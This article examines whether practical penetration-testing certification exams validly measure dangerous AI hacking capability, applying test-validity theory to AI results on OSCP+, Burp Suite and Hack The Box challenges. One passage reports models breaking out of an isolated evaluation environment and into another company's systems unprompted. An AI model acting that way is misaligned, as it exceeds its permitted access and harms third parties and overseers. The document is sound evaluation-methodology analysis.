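# Are Hands-On Certification Exams Valid Measures of Dangerous AI Capability?

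## What practical exams test, and what a danger claim needs

In a practical exam, a candidate for a credential carries out a task and an examiner judges the result. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their computer systems and report the weak points, earn some of their credentials this way, as do many welders and laboratory technicians. AI systems can now operate computers as well as produce text, and people have begun to give them these exams. The results bear on whether a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as conducting cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon.

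In early 2026 a blogger writing as azisaz had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, attempt two practice exams for the Burp Suite Certified Practitioner credential. The model solved both with occasional guidance from its human operator. The credential comes from PortSwigger, which makes Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and altering web traffic. According to PortSwigger's *Hints and guidance for your exam*, candidates face a deliberately vulnerable web application and must get into an ordinary user's account, then reach the administrator's interface, then read a secret file from the server and submit its contents.

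For azisaz, the result was a way to spare skilled testers repetitive work. Another reader could conclude that the model is dangerous because passing a hacking exam shows it can hack. Researchers have drawn milder versions of this conclusion. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025) tried language models on beginner capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises where the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. It concluded that such models are "potentially lowering the expertise barrier for attackers". Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) drew a similar lesson about attackers after the company entered its model in hacking contests for people. Both conclusions are plausible, but a claim about attackers depends on who they are, what they could already do and how well their targets defend themselves, and a score on a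 hacking exercise gives very little information about these things.

### Why evaluators like credential exams

A developer that tests its own model for danger chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the level that counts as worrying, and it has a commercial interest in the result. For a credential exam, an outside body has already chosen the tasks and scoring rule and set a pass mark, in order to sort human candidates. On the OSCP+, a penetration-testing credential from the training company OffSec, a candidate needs 70 points out of 100. For US engineering licensing exams, subject-matter experts determine the ability level a candidate must reach, and NCEES, the council that runs the exams, then adjusts scores for small differences in difficulty between versions, according to its *Examinee Guide* (2026). NCEES does not publish the passing score. A minister or legislator would need hardly any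 explanation to understand that an AI system passed the exam penetration testers take, whereas a score of 62% on an unfamiliar benchmark would mean little to them.

These exams set their standard for people working under specific conditions, though. OffSec forbids candidates to use AI chatbots, automatic exploitation tools and mass vulnerability scanners because it wants to evaluate skill in finding and exploiting weaknesses, "not in automating the process". NCEES test centres check a government photo ID and scan the veins of the examinee's palm. A model cannot sit either exam under those rules. When someone reports that an AI system has passed a professional exam, it is safe to assume that it passed a practice version or a reconstruction, under conditions the tester chose. The practice version may also be smaller. PortSwigger's practice exam gives candidates two hours and one vulnerable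 application, compared with four hours and two applications in the real exam.

### Written, simulated and physical exams

People use "professional exam" for three quite different formats.

- **Written exams.** ASCP (2025), the American Society for Clinical Pathology, certifies medical laboratory scientists with 100 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours.
- **Simulated performance exams.** OffSec gives OSCP+ candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a simulated network.
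- **Physical practicals.** In an apprenticeship assessment published by Skills for Health, a British training body, an independent assessor watches for three hours while the apprentice prepares and performs a laboratory experiment, test or task.

Only simulated performance exams and physical practicals count as practical exams here. That excludes many of the most famous credentials, including most engineering licences. In the United States, the licensing exam for civil engineers has 80 questions over eight hours. Most questions on NCEES exams are multiple choice, and for the rest the examinee clicks on part of a graphic, drags items into order or types in a number. NCEES gives no partial credit. Examinees don't have to design a bridge, so a headline that an AI system has "passed the engineering exam" usually means only that it answered questions, however hard they were.

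A credential's title is a poor guide to its exam format. The ASCP certificate is for laboratory work, but candidates can pass the exam without doing any. Other credentials mix formats. For the British Laboratory Technician apprenticeship, SIAS (2024), a company that supplies training and assessment material, lists a 40-question multiple-choice test and observation of practical work in the workplace. Engineering trades do have physical practicals. WABO (2023), the association of building officials in Washington State, requires approved examiners to witness welding tests and approve the finished test pieces. When a credential mixes formats, an AI system's high score on the multiple-choice test is no evidence that it can do the practical work.

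An exam's format also determines what is being tested. A language model can take most of a written exam directly, but for a simulated performance exam it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Azisaz ran Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting its models work on a computer, and connected it to a real browser and to Burp Suite, so that the model could click through pages, read the raw traffic and resend altered requests. Without a scaffold, the model could only have described an attack. In a physical practical, a person or robot has to do the pipetting or welding, so the result reflects the performance of both the model and its helper.

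Results on simulated exams depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, scaffolds, tools and training to get a model's best performance. Researchers had considered one set of high-school-level CTFs hard for language models. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, attributed the difficulty to weak elicitation and found the challenges easy with a simple prompting strategy and basic tools. Human help, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is. Azisaz described the model as doing the work autonomously but also mentioned occasionally nudging it in the right direction, and a well-timed nudge can help a great deal on a task where each stage unlocks the next.

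A cyber range, which is similar to a CTF or credential exam, is a simulated computer network on which a person or a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. Anthropic has run its models on a range that reproduces the data breach at the credit agency Equifax, and the goal is to steal the simulated personal records. The OSCP+ falls between a CTF and a cyber range. Its candidates retrieve small proof files, which work like flags. But three of its six machines form a linked set under Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation, and that part resembles a very small range.

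### Three claims that a score might support

Suppose the exam was fair and the model passed it without help. Someone who cites the result as evidence of danger could still mean any of the following:

- **Solo ability:** the model can do the task alone.
- **Uplift:** people do the task better with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.
- **Added risk:** releasing the model would make real harm more likely or more severe.

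A model with solo ability does not necessarily give its user uplift or add risk when released. Suppose a model can break into a web server through one well-known hole, with no human help. A professional who already does this reliably every week does it no better with the model, and so gets no uplift. A beginner who could never have done it does get uplift. But if the operators of every server worth attacking have already patched the hole, the beginner can't use the new skill on any of them, and releasing the model adds no risk by that route.

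The dependence can also fail in the other direction, because a model that cannot finish a task alone may still provide uplift as an excellent tutor for someone who can nearly finish it. And a model can cause harm with no malicious user to uplift. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any attacker asking them to. So the three claims are best treated as separate questions, each needing its own evidence, though evidence for one will often change how likely the others are.

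Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, show how much measurements of uplift and solo ability can differ in practice. RAND first measured uplift by giving people a set of CTFs and chatbots to help them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to AI agents that worked with very little human guidance, which comes close to measuring solo ability. The two studies led to very different conclusions about what AI meant for novice hackers. The agents also ran on newer models than the chatbots, so the change of method does not explain the whole gap. Still, neither study's result would have been a good guide to the other's. On risk, Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be strengthening defenders as well, which a CTF leaves out because nobody defends in it.

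Uplift depends on a baseline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study as a comparison between people who have access to an AI system and people who have some relevant alternative, such as the internet without AI. A model may give a novice large uplift over a search engine but none over last year's free model. The report calls the corresponding idea for harm marginal risk, the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An exam pass has no such baseline. It compares the model with a pass mark, but the people who matter for a misuse assessment are mostly those who would fail the exam without help.

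### What a danger claim has to specify

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder that may or may not reach it. A state programme already has most of the rungs it needs, while a novice has only a few. AI can add some of the missing rungs, such as code, plans or troubleshooting help, but not others. For example, it can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

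According to CSIS, an evaluation should establish which outcome and actor it concerns, what bottleneck the model removes, and how much removing it changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved. It should also record what human help is still needed, what physical barriers remain, and whether defenders gain from the same ability.

The Burp Suite practice exams cover part of this list. They give real evidence about one bottleneck, finding several web vulnerabilities and chaining them together, and azisaz's nudges give some idea of the human help still needed. However, the outcome is a file on a practice server, and the result isn't tied to a particular actor. PortSwigger also tells candidates that each application contains vulnerabilities and that it does not hide the pages that contain them, while an attacker looking at a company's website gets no such assurance.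 An argument from this result to danger needs other evidence for the missing items.

A bespoke evaluation is a test that researchers design to measure a dangerous capability of AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used at Google DeepMind. Analysts first identify concrete, plausible ways a malicious actor could use a model to cause severe harm. They then define a suite of tasks that represent the abilities involved and test whether the model can score highly on it. The developer also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which its safety policy requires extra safeguards, and maps each one to a measurable score. The developer typically aims to show that the model stays below those scores. If it does, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that no safeguards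 are needed yet.

Credential exam designers, by contrast, start from a job and ask what a competent person in it should be able to do. PortSwigger and NCEES had no reason to work out how a passing candidate might cause a catastrophe. The tasks in a bespoke evaluation are also a stand-in for the real thing, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. But the developers of a bespoke evaluation have at least written down how a score could lead to harm, so others can dispute their reasoning. Anyone who wants to compare a practical exam result with a capability threshold has to construct that reasoning afterwards, for a test designed for a different purpose.

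## The argument from exam score to dangerous capability

Psychologists and educational researchers have spent decades working out when a test score justifies a claim about the person who earned it, a question they call validity. Their methods also apply to claims about AI systems, such as "this model passed a penetration-testing exam, so it can help attack real companies."

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

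The same test can support one inference and fail to support another. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. For example, a pass on the OSCP+ may be good evidence that a person can handle a junior penetration testing job but poor evidence that a language model could break into a bank.

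A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or skill at hacking. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for cases without an adequate criterion, meaning a real-world outcome that the score should predict, such as how well job applicants later perform at work. A hacking exam for AI systems lacks such a criterion, because nobody can have a system attack a thousand companies without their consent and count how many it breaks into.

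In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treated every other kind of validity as part of construct validity. He argued that validity concerns what scores mean, which depends on the questions, the people taking the test and the setting. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, likewise ties validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

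It is even harder to separate the test taker from the setting with AI systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as produced jointly by a model, a test version, a prompting or agent set-up, a computing budget and a grader. By that reasoning, azisaz's result on the Burp Suite practice exams reflects Sonnet 4.6 working with a browser, Burp Suite and a human who sometimes nudged it.

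### Four inferences from a pass to a decision

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, turned these principles into a procedure. The tester writes out each step from the performance to the decision and the assumption behind it, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes the four inferences Kane identified. For the claim about attacking companies, they are as follows.

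| Inference | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The recorded pass reflects what the model did. | The logs show that the operator supplied a decisive step, or that the model reached the file through a fault in the exam. |
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on other tasks the examiners could have set. | The model fails other versions of the same exam. |
| Extrapolation | Success on the exam goes with success against real companies, or with being useful to someone attacking them. | Models that pass do no better against real networks, and help attackers no more, than models that fail. |
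| Decision | Ability at this level justifies the proposed response, such as delaying a release. | The response costs more than the harm it prevents, perhaps because equally able models are already free to download. |

**Scoring** is usually the most secure step when success means retrieving a hidden file, because the candidate either has the file or doesn't. With AI systems, the tester can also log every command. Messick suggests asking human examinees to think aloud to find out how they reached their answers, which is a much cruder method. Azisaz's nudges are a scoring problem, and rerunning the exams without them would settle it.

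Open-ended answers are harder to score. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho used language models to compare each agent's report with a master list of vulnerabilities. The software sometimes split one reported finding into several, which made the agents look less precise than they were.

**Generalisation** is a weak point of practical exams because the tasks take so long that an exam can include only a few. Messick describes a conflict between examining a few tasks in depth and covering enough of them to generalise. The OSCP+ has six machines, while a multiple-choice exam can include a hundred questions. Ho's pilot gave four small or inexpensive models thirty minutes on each of two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 listed vulnerabilities but only 2 of the plant's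 10. Claude Haiku found 7 and 8, respectively. An examiner who had used only the website would have ranked GPT-5.1 Codex Mini first.

Ho analyses the pilot with generalisability theory, a branch of statistics that splits a score into parts:

$$Y_{ms} = \mu + M_m + S_s + (MS)_{ms}$$

Here $Y_{ms}$ is the score of model $m$ on scenario $s$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $M_m$ is how much better the model does in general, $S_s$ is how much easier the scenario is, and $(MS)_{ms}$ is how well the model suits that scenario. $M_m$ is the term that matters for generalising, but a single exam result can't separate it from $(MS)_{ms}$. Ho applied the formula to scores for operating safely, meaning without disrupting the target or mishandling its data. Differences between models made up 75% of the variance and the model-by-scenario term 22%. With only four models and one run per combination, these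 figures are very rough, and the 22% includes luck.

**Extrapolation** extends the argument beyond the test environment. Kane's scheme treats it as a separate step from generalisation. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, explains that generalisation covers the tasks the syllabus allows examiners to set, while extrapolation covers the wider domain that people care about. A model could pass every possible version of the OSCP+ and still fail against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and cut it off.

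Evidence for this step is scarce across AI safety research. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and autonomous replication. None had high external validity, meaning strong grounds to expect the same findings in real deployment. They add that researchers may be unable to meet that standard responsibly for the most dangerous properties. Testing is easier in cybersecurity than in most fields because a company can consent to having a model attack its live network, although it will set limits that a criminal would ignore.

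The **decision** inference can fail even when the first three hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The result is strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening. Antigen levels are often raised in men without cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve outcomes. The test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Cizek goes further in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, treating the meaning of a score and the case for using it as separate concerns that need different methods. A developer could correctly conclude that a model can attack poorly defended companies and still have to work out whether withholding the model would protect anyone.

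Published validation studies tend to offer less evidence for the later steps in this chain. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* (2026) examines a practical assessment in which staff prepare a surgical robot. It reports support for scoring and generalisation and partial support for extrapolation, but concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using the assessment for accreditation. *AgentStripes* (2026) applies Kane's framework to its own scheme for rating AI agents and offers evidence for only parts of the scoring and generalisation steps.

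More evidence for an early step does not make up for a gap in a later one. Kane compares the argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out a further problem for AI, where different groups often produce the evidence for each step and someone combines it afterwards. Suppose one team shows that a model passes the exam with a human nudging it, and another shows that an older model, working alone, can get into a real network. Each result may be sound, but together they don't show that any one system can do both.

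### What an exam misses and what else affects the score

Messick names two general threats to construct validity and thinks every assessment suffers from both to some extent. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than that ability raises or lowers the scores.

Ho's pilot gives an example of under-representation. Claude Haiku found the most vulnerabilities at the simulated water plant, but the plant passed only 17% of its functionality checks while the model was at work. A test that counted vulnerabilities would have ranked the model first and left out the disruption. The omission also matters for claims about attackers. An intruder who wants to steal data quietly has to avoid crashing the target's systems, so a model this disruptive may be less useful to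 a thief than its score suggests, though perhaps more useful to a saboteur.

Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a musician who gets a familiar piece in a sight-reading test. The equivalent for an AI system is contamination, in which exposure to an exam's tasks or solutions makes its score overstate its ability. A model would face irrelevant difficulty if it could exploit a server but could not operate the exam's remote-desktop window. Giving it a plain command line would then raise its score without improving its hacking skill.

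Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the claim the exam score is meant to support, which is easy to overlook when an exam designed for people is used to test AI. OffSec's ban on automatic exploitation tools makes sense for judging a candidate. But a real attacker can use any tool that works, so for a claim about danger, skill with those tools is part of the ability being measured. Holding an AI system to OffSec's rules would make the exam fairer by human standards but might make it less informative for a risk assessor.

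### Borrowing an exam made for people

People were arguing about exams and AI before models could attempt practical exams. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing exam for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's technical report presented the model's results on many academic and professional tests alongside the distribution of human scores.

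Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) challenged GPT-4's reported percentile. That figure seemed to be based on February sittings, which attract many people who failed the previous July. Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a July group. Among only those who passed, he estimated that it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Each comparison used the same GPT-4 answers but a different group of test-takers.

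Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a more basic criticism in 2023. They argued that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge and underemphasise practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard way, and that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Even a correct percentile would therefore have been a poor guide to whether GPT-4 could do legal work. The criticism also applies to later, much more capable models, because it doesn't depend on how high the score is.

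Exams work for people because human skills tend to occur together. A person who can break into six machines in a day has usually spent years around computers. They can probably also read unfamiliar documentation, recognise when an attack has gone wrong and keep track of a project for a month, so examiners don't have to test these skills separately. A model may have acquired its exam skills differently, without the other skills a person would have.

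Psychologists have a formal version of this worry, called measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same true ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues state the condition as

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the true ability, $g$ the group and $F$ the distribution of scores. Researchers often test it with a simple model of each item:

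$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

For a hacking exam, $X_i$ could be the points a candidate earns on machine $i$, and $\xi$ the candidate's ability to attack real companies. Then $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that ability affects the score, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline that does not depend on that ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Scores could mean something different for models than for people in two ways. If models have a higher $\alpha_i$, perhaps because they have read thousands of write-ups of similar machines, a model will outscore a human who is equally good at real attacks. If models have a lower $\lambda_i$, a rise in exam scores from one model to the next will be weaker evidence about real attacks than the same rise would be in people.

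*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that test developers check for this when they move a test from one human population to another. To do the same for the OSCP+, researchers would need results on each machine from many human candidates and many models. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests made for AI.

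Most of the evidence behind that conclusion comes from tests of personality and attitudes. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes inversely related to it. This casts serious doubt on questionnaires, where a model can profess one attitude and then act on another. It applies only weakly to hacking exams, where a model has to carry out the task itself, such as getting a secret file off a server.

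Models' skills are also somewhat correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined the scores of 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting, on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. So a model that outscores other models on a hacking exam is probably better at many other things too. But a model that matches a human professional on the exam may not match that person in the rest of the job, although a pass mark encourages that comparison.

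### When the exam is the task

Defenders of practical exams can reply that much of this theory concerns hidden traits, while a practical exam lets an examiner watch the task itself. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for such cases, writing that when a test is a work sample, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself". If a model logs in as an administrator by exploiting a web vulnerability, the examiner needs no theory of its mind to conclude that it can exploit that vulnerability in those conditions, and measurement invariance hardly matters for a claim this narrow.

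This reply is good, and it separates practical exams from the bar exam. Its strength depends on how closely real targets resemble the exam. Some companies do run neglected, unmonitored web applications with well-known flaws, and the exam is close to a sample of an attack on them. It is less like an attack on a large bank with a monitoring team, yet the claim about "real companies" covers both. Cook and Hatala note that people rarely care how someone performs in a simulation for its own sake. They want to know how that person performs in real life, and watching the simulation closely doesn't tell them.

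### Do credentials predict performance in people?

If exams predicted little about the people they were made for, there would be no reason to expect them to predict more about AI systems. The best evidence on how well they predict human performance comes from medicine. In a 2007 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors for up to 12 years of practice. The doctors had all taken Canada's clinical skills exam, in which candidates examine and talk to actors playing patients. Those with lower communication scores had more complaints that the authorities upheld or took seriously after investigation, and the scores helped predict these complaints beyond what a written exam could. A score two standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between an average candidate and one near the bottom, was associated with a 38% higher rate of such complaints.

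Written exams can predict outcomes too. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania in which the doctor had trained abroad. A doctor's score being one standard deviation higher on a US licensing exam in clinical knowledge was associated with about 4% lower patient mortality.

These relationships are real but modest. They probably understate how well the exams predict performance, because people who fail a licensing exam don't go on to treat patients and so are missing from the data. The medical evidence is still patchy. A 2013 review cited by Cook and Hatala found more than 400 studies evaluating simulation-based assessments of health professionals, with frequent and serious shortcomings in the evidence.

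Employers ask for the OSCP, which suggests that they find it useful, but there seems to be no published study that followed candidates for a security credential and compared their exam scores with the quality of their later penetration tests. Even if a study found a strong relationship, it would be evidence about people. Cook and Hatala say that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group in which researchers collected it, and that relationship could depend on a combination of skills that people have and a model may lack.

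### Benchmarks have the same gap

Tests made for AI often come with little evidence of validity either. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and some of that evidence was only a suggestion that the design reflected what users want. Just 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

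The review also found that 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of reusing such material with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This is harmless when testing people, but a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

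The review covered academic conferences, so it left out many tests that AI companies develop and run themselves. Two reviewers coding the same paper also agreed only moderately. Even so, the review shows that a benchmark isn't necessarily a better measure than an exam just because researchers made it for AI.

Researchers who do check validity can get conflicting answers. Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's study imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu ran two tests of whether these four measure anything beyond general ability. The structural test checked whether they form a factor, meaning a group of benchmarks whose scores move together more than general ability would explain. Under a rule fixed in advance, they did not. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A single average score explained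 77% of the variation in the four work-related benchmarks, while three factors explained 81%, so this test, unlike the first, found something beyond general ability. The gain was small, and it reversed under prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well.

A pass on a hacking exam might likewise show a specific talent for intrusion, or only that the model is strong in general, which a risk assessor would already know from other benchmarks. Zhu recommends running both tests and saying which one a validity claim relies on. But Zhu's tests compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so a hacking exam could pass both and still predict nothing about real attacks. Researchers need an outside criterion to check this, such as results from authorised attacks on live networks or from uplift studies.

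## Penetration-testing exams: what they cover and how AI has scored

Even penetration-testing exams differ a lot in how closely they resemble a real attack. This section covers the OSCP+, the Burp Suite Certified Practitioner (BSCP) and the Certified Penetration Testing Specialist (CPTS). The CPTS comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice and training.

### The OSCP+

OffSec's *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026) lists the points for each of the six machines. Three are standalone and worth 20 points each, with 10 for breaking in and 10 for privilege escalation, which means going from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. The other three form the linked Active Directory set, worth 40 points in total. For this set, OffSec gives candidates a username and password at the start to simulate a breach that has already happened.

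Candidates can reach the pass mark of 70 in several ways. One might take over the whole linked set and get an ordinary account on each stand-alone machine. Another might take full control of all three stand-alone machines and only the first machine in the linked set. Both receive the same credential, although the second has shown little or no ability to move through a network. So if someone reports that a model passed the OSCP+, it helps to know which points it earned. Every route still requires at least 30 points from the stand-alone machines, so anyone who passes must break into at least two of them without a supplied password.

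To prove a break-in, the candidate opens the proof file on the target from a live command line and takes a screenshot showing its contents and the machine's address. Candidates get no points for a machine without this screenshot. They also submit the contents of each file through a control panel, which by design does not show whether they are correct. If an attack breaks a machine, the candidate can restore it to its original state. OffSec allows 24 resets and will renew the allowance once.

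After the practical part, candidates have another 24 hours to submit a written report. It must be thorough enough for a technically competent reader to repeat every attack, and poor documentation can reduce the score to zero. OffSec weights the exam's subject areas at 33% for documenting findings, 26% for Active Directory, 18% for privilege escalation, 12% for identifying vulnerabilities and 11% for exploiting systems. This weighting suits employers, whose clients pay for the report, but criminals don't need to write one, so a third of the weight is on a skill irrelevant to how dangerous a model is. A model that took over all six machines without taking the required screenshots would fail the exam, though it would be just as dangerous as one that documented the same attacks and passed.

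The rules on tools also reflect OffSec's aim of testing the person. Candidates may use Nmap, a standard network scanner, and the free edition of Burp Suite. They may use most of Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made exploits, but only against one machine of their choice. The ban on AI chatbots extends to the reporting phase.

OffSec does not expect candidates to discover new kinds of flaw. Candidates who use a published exploit unchanged only have to link to it in their report, and those who modify one have to explain the changes. The exam therefore seems to test whether a candidate can recognise a known weakness, find or adapt an exploit for it and get the exploit to work. These skills are still useful to attackers, since many real systems go unpatched.

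### The BSCP and the CPTS

The BSCP covers only web applications, and candidates work through each one in the three stages described earlier. They must exploit each flaw, not just find it, to reach the next stage. The exam is otherwise more permissive than OffSec's. It is open book, and PortSwigger recommends its automated scanner to anyone who gets stuck, while OffSec bans the paid edition of Burp Suite that includes it.

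Some of the exam conditions are easier than a real attacker could expect. According to PortSwigger's *How to get your certification*, each application has at most one simulated user, who visits the homepage every 15 seconds and clicks any link in an email from the application. PortSwigger also supplies lists of usernames and passwords for candidates who find a way to guess accounts. These arrangements save time in a four-hour exam, but they remove the uncertainty about whether a victim will visit the page or click the link.

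The CPTS is the closest of the three to a professional engagement. Hack The Box's *Launching HTB CPTS* (2022) describes an exam that begins, like a client job, with a letter of engagement setting out the scope and objectives. Candidates then have ten days to test web applications and a company-style network from outside and inside. They submit flags and a commercial-grade report with advice on fixing the problems. An instructor checks the points first and then evaluates the report. According to a candidate who blogs as thekeym4ker, passing requires 85 points, which means capturing at least 12 of the 14 flags.

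Before the exam, candidates must complete a 28-module course, including attacks on more than 270 practice targets. Hack The Box lists automated exploitation among the skills they need, and one module teaches SQLMap, a tool that OffSec bans by name. An AI system that freely used such tools, as Hack The Box teaches candidates to do, would break OffSec's rules.

### Claude on the BSCP practice exams

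The best-documented AI result on any of these credentials is probably azisaz's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the first practice exam in about 40 minutes and the second in about 25, with two hours allowed for each. Both exams required chaining three flaws. The model used the first to take over a user's session, the second to gain administrator access through the database, and the third to run code on the server.

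All of this was practice material. Before the two exams, the same set-up had completed 25 exercises from PortSwigger's Web Security Academy, which PortSwigger recommends as preparation for the exam. They covered 14 categories of vulnerability, and azisaz formally documented 19 of the exercises. The exercises may also have helped azisaz refine the set-up, although a model doesn't normally learn from one session to the next unless someone saves its notes.

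The human started the environment, pointed the model at the target and nudged it occasionally. Azisaz adds that no scripts or ready-made attack inputs were involved. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote the article, with "a word or two" from azisaz, so much of the evidence for the model's independence is its own account of its work. A complete log, including every message from the human, would be much better evidence.

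The same set-up would probably have enough time for the real exam. At the pace azisaz reports, the model would finish the exam's two applications in a little over an hour, and the exam allows four. According to PortSwigger's *Practice exams*, the practice versions simulate a real test situation, so there is no obvious reason to expect the real exam to be much harder.

Reliability is harder to judge from two successes. A system that could solve only half of such applications would still solve two out of two a quarter of the time, and it would pass the real exam equally often, because a candidate has to complete both applications. PortSwigger allows unlimited retakes of the practice exams, so a report of success is much more informative if it gives the number of attempts. The model's training data may also have included solutions, because bloggers have been writing about the practice exams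 since the credential was new, as h0j3n did in *BurpSuite Certified Practitioner Practice Exam*.

Despite these doubts, the result is fairly good evidence that a lightly supervised model from early 2026 could find and chain common web flaws in an application it had been told was vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence that the model could do so reliably without supervision.

### AI on Hack The Box machines

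There seems to be no published attempt by an AI system at the CPTS exam itself, but there are results on Hack The Box's practice targets. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) tested an agent on three of these targets, each a single simulated computer much like the stand-alone ones in the OSCP+. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and started with only the target's network address. A human only supplied the target and guarded against unsafe actions. All three targets came out after GPT-4o's training cutoff, which reduces the chance that the model had seen solutions.

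The agent completed between 15% and 25% of the subtasks. Henke did almost as well working through the same machines by hand with the ordinary ChatGPT interface. The agent cost $96.20 in total, compared with $20 for a month of ChatGPT, so automation brought little benefit at that point. The same performance would look worse on the OSCP+, because OffSec gives points on a stand-alone machine only for breaking in and for taking full control. An agent could therefore finish a quarter of the subtasks and earn no points.

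Models of that period did much better on isolated steps. Henke reviews a study by Happe and colleagues in which GPT-4 typically solved 75–100% of test cases in Linux privilege escalation, where the model already had access to the machine. Connecting the steps was the hard part. Henke points out that the number of places to look for a flaw grows quickly, and that deciding where to look first often takes intuition. A practical exam tests this ability to connect steps, which is an advantage over a benchmark of separate exercises.

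Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (February 2026) reports a larger test. Ten models attempted each of ten web challenges ten times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Every model had the same prompt and tools and no human help. A run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct flag within 100 turns.

Most models solved the easiest challenges nearly every time, and all did much worse at medium difficulty. At the hard level, Gemini 3 Pro solved two challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one challenge once, and the other eight models solved none. Hack The Box compared the models' performance on easy tasks to junior penetration testers' but said it was "not sufficient for real engagements".

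These scores are better read as a minimum than as a measure of the models' full ability. Giving every model the same scaffold makes the comparison fair but leaves little room to elicit each one's best performance. Safety training also made some models hesitate, which lowers a score without showing a lack of skill. However, the agents could check immediately whether a flag was right, which OSCP+ candidates can't do. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

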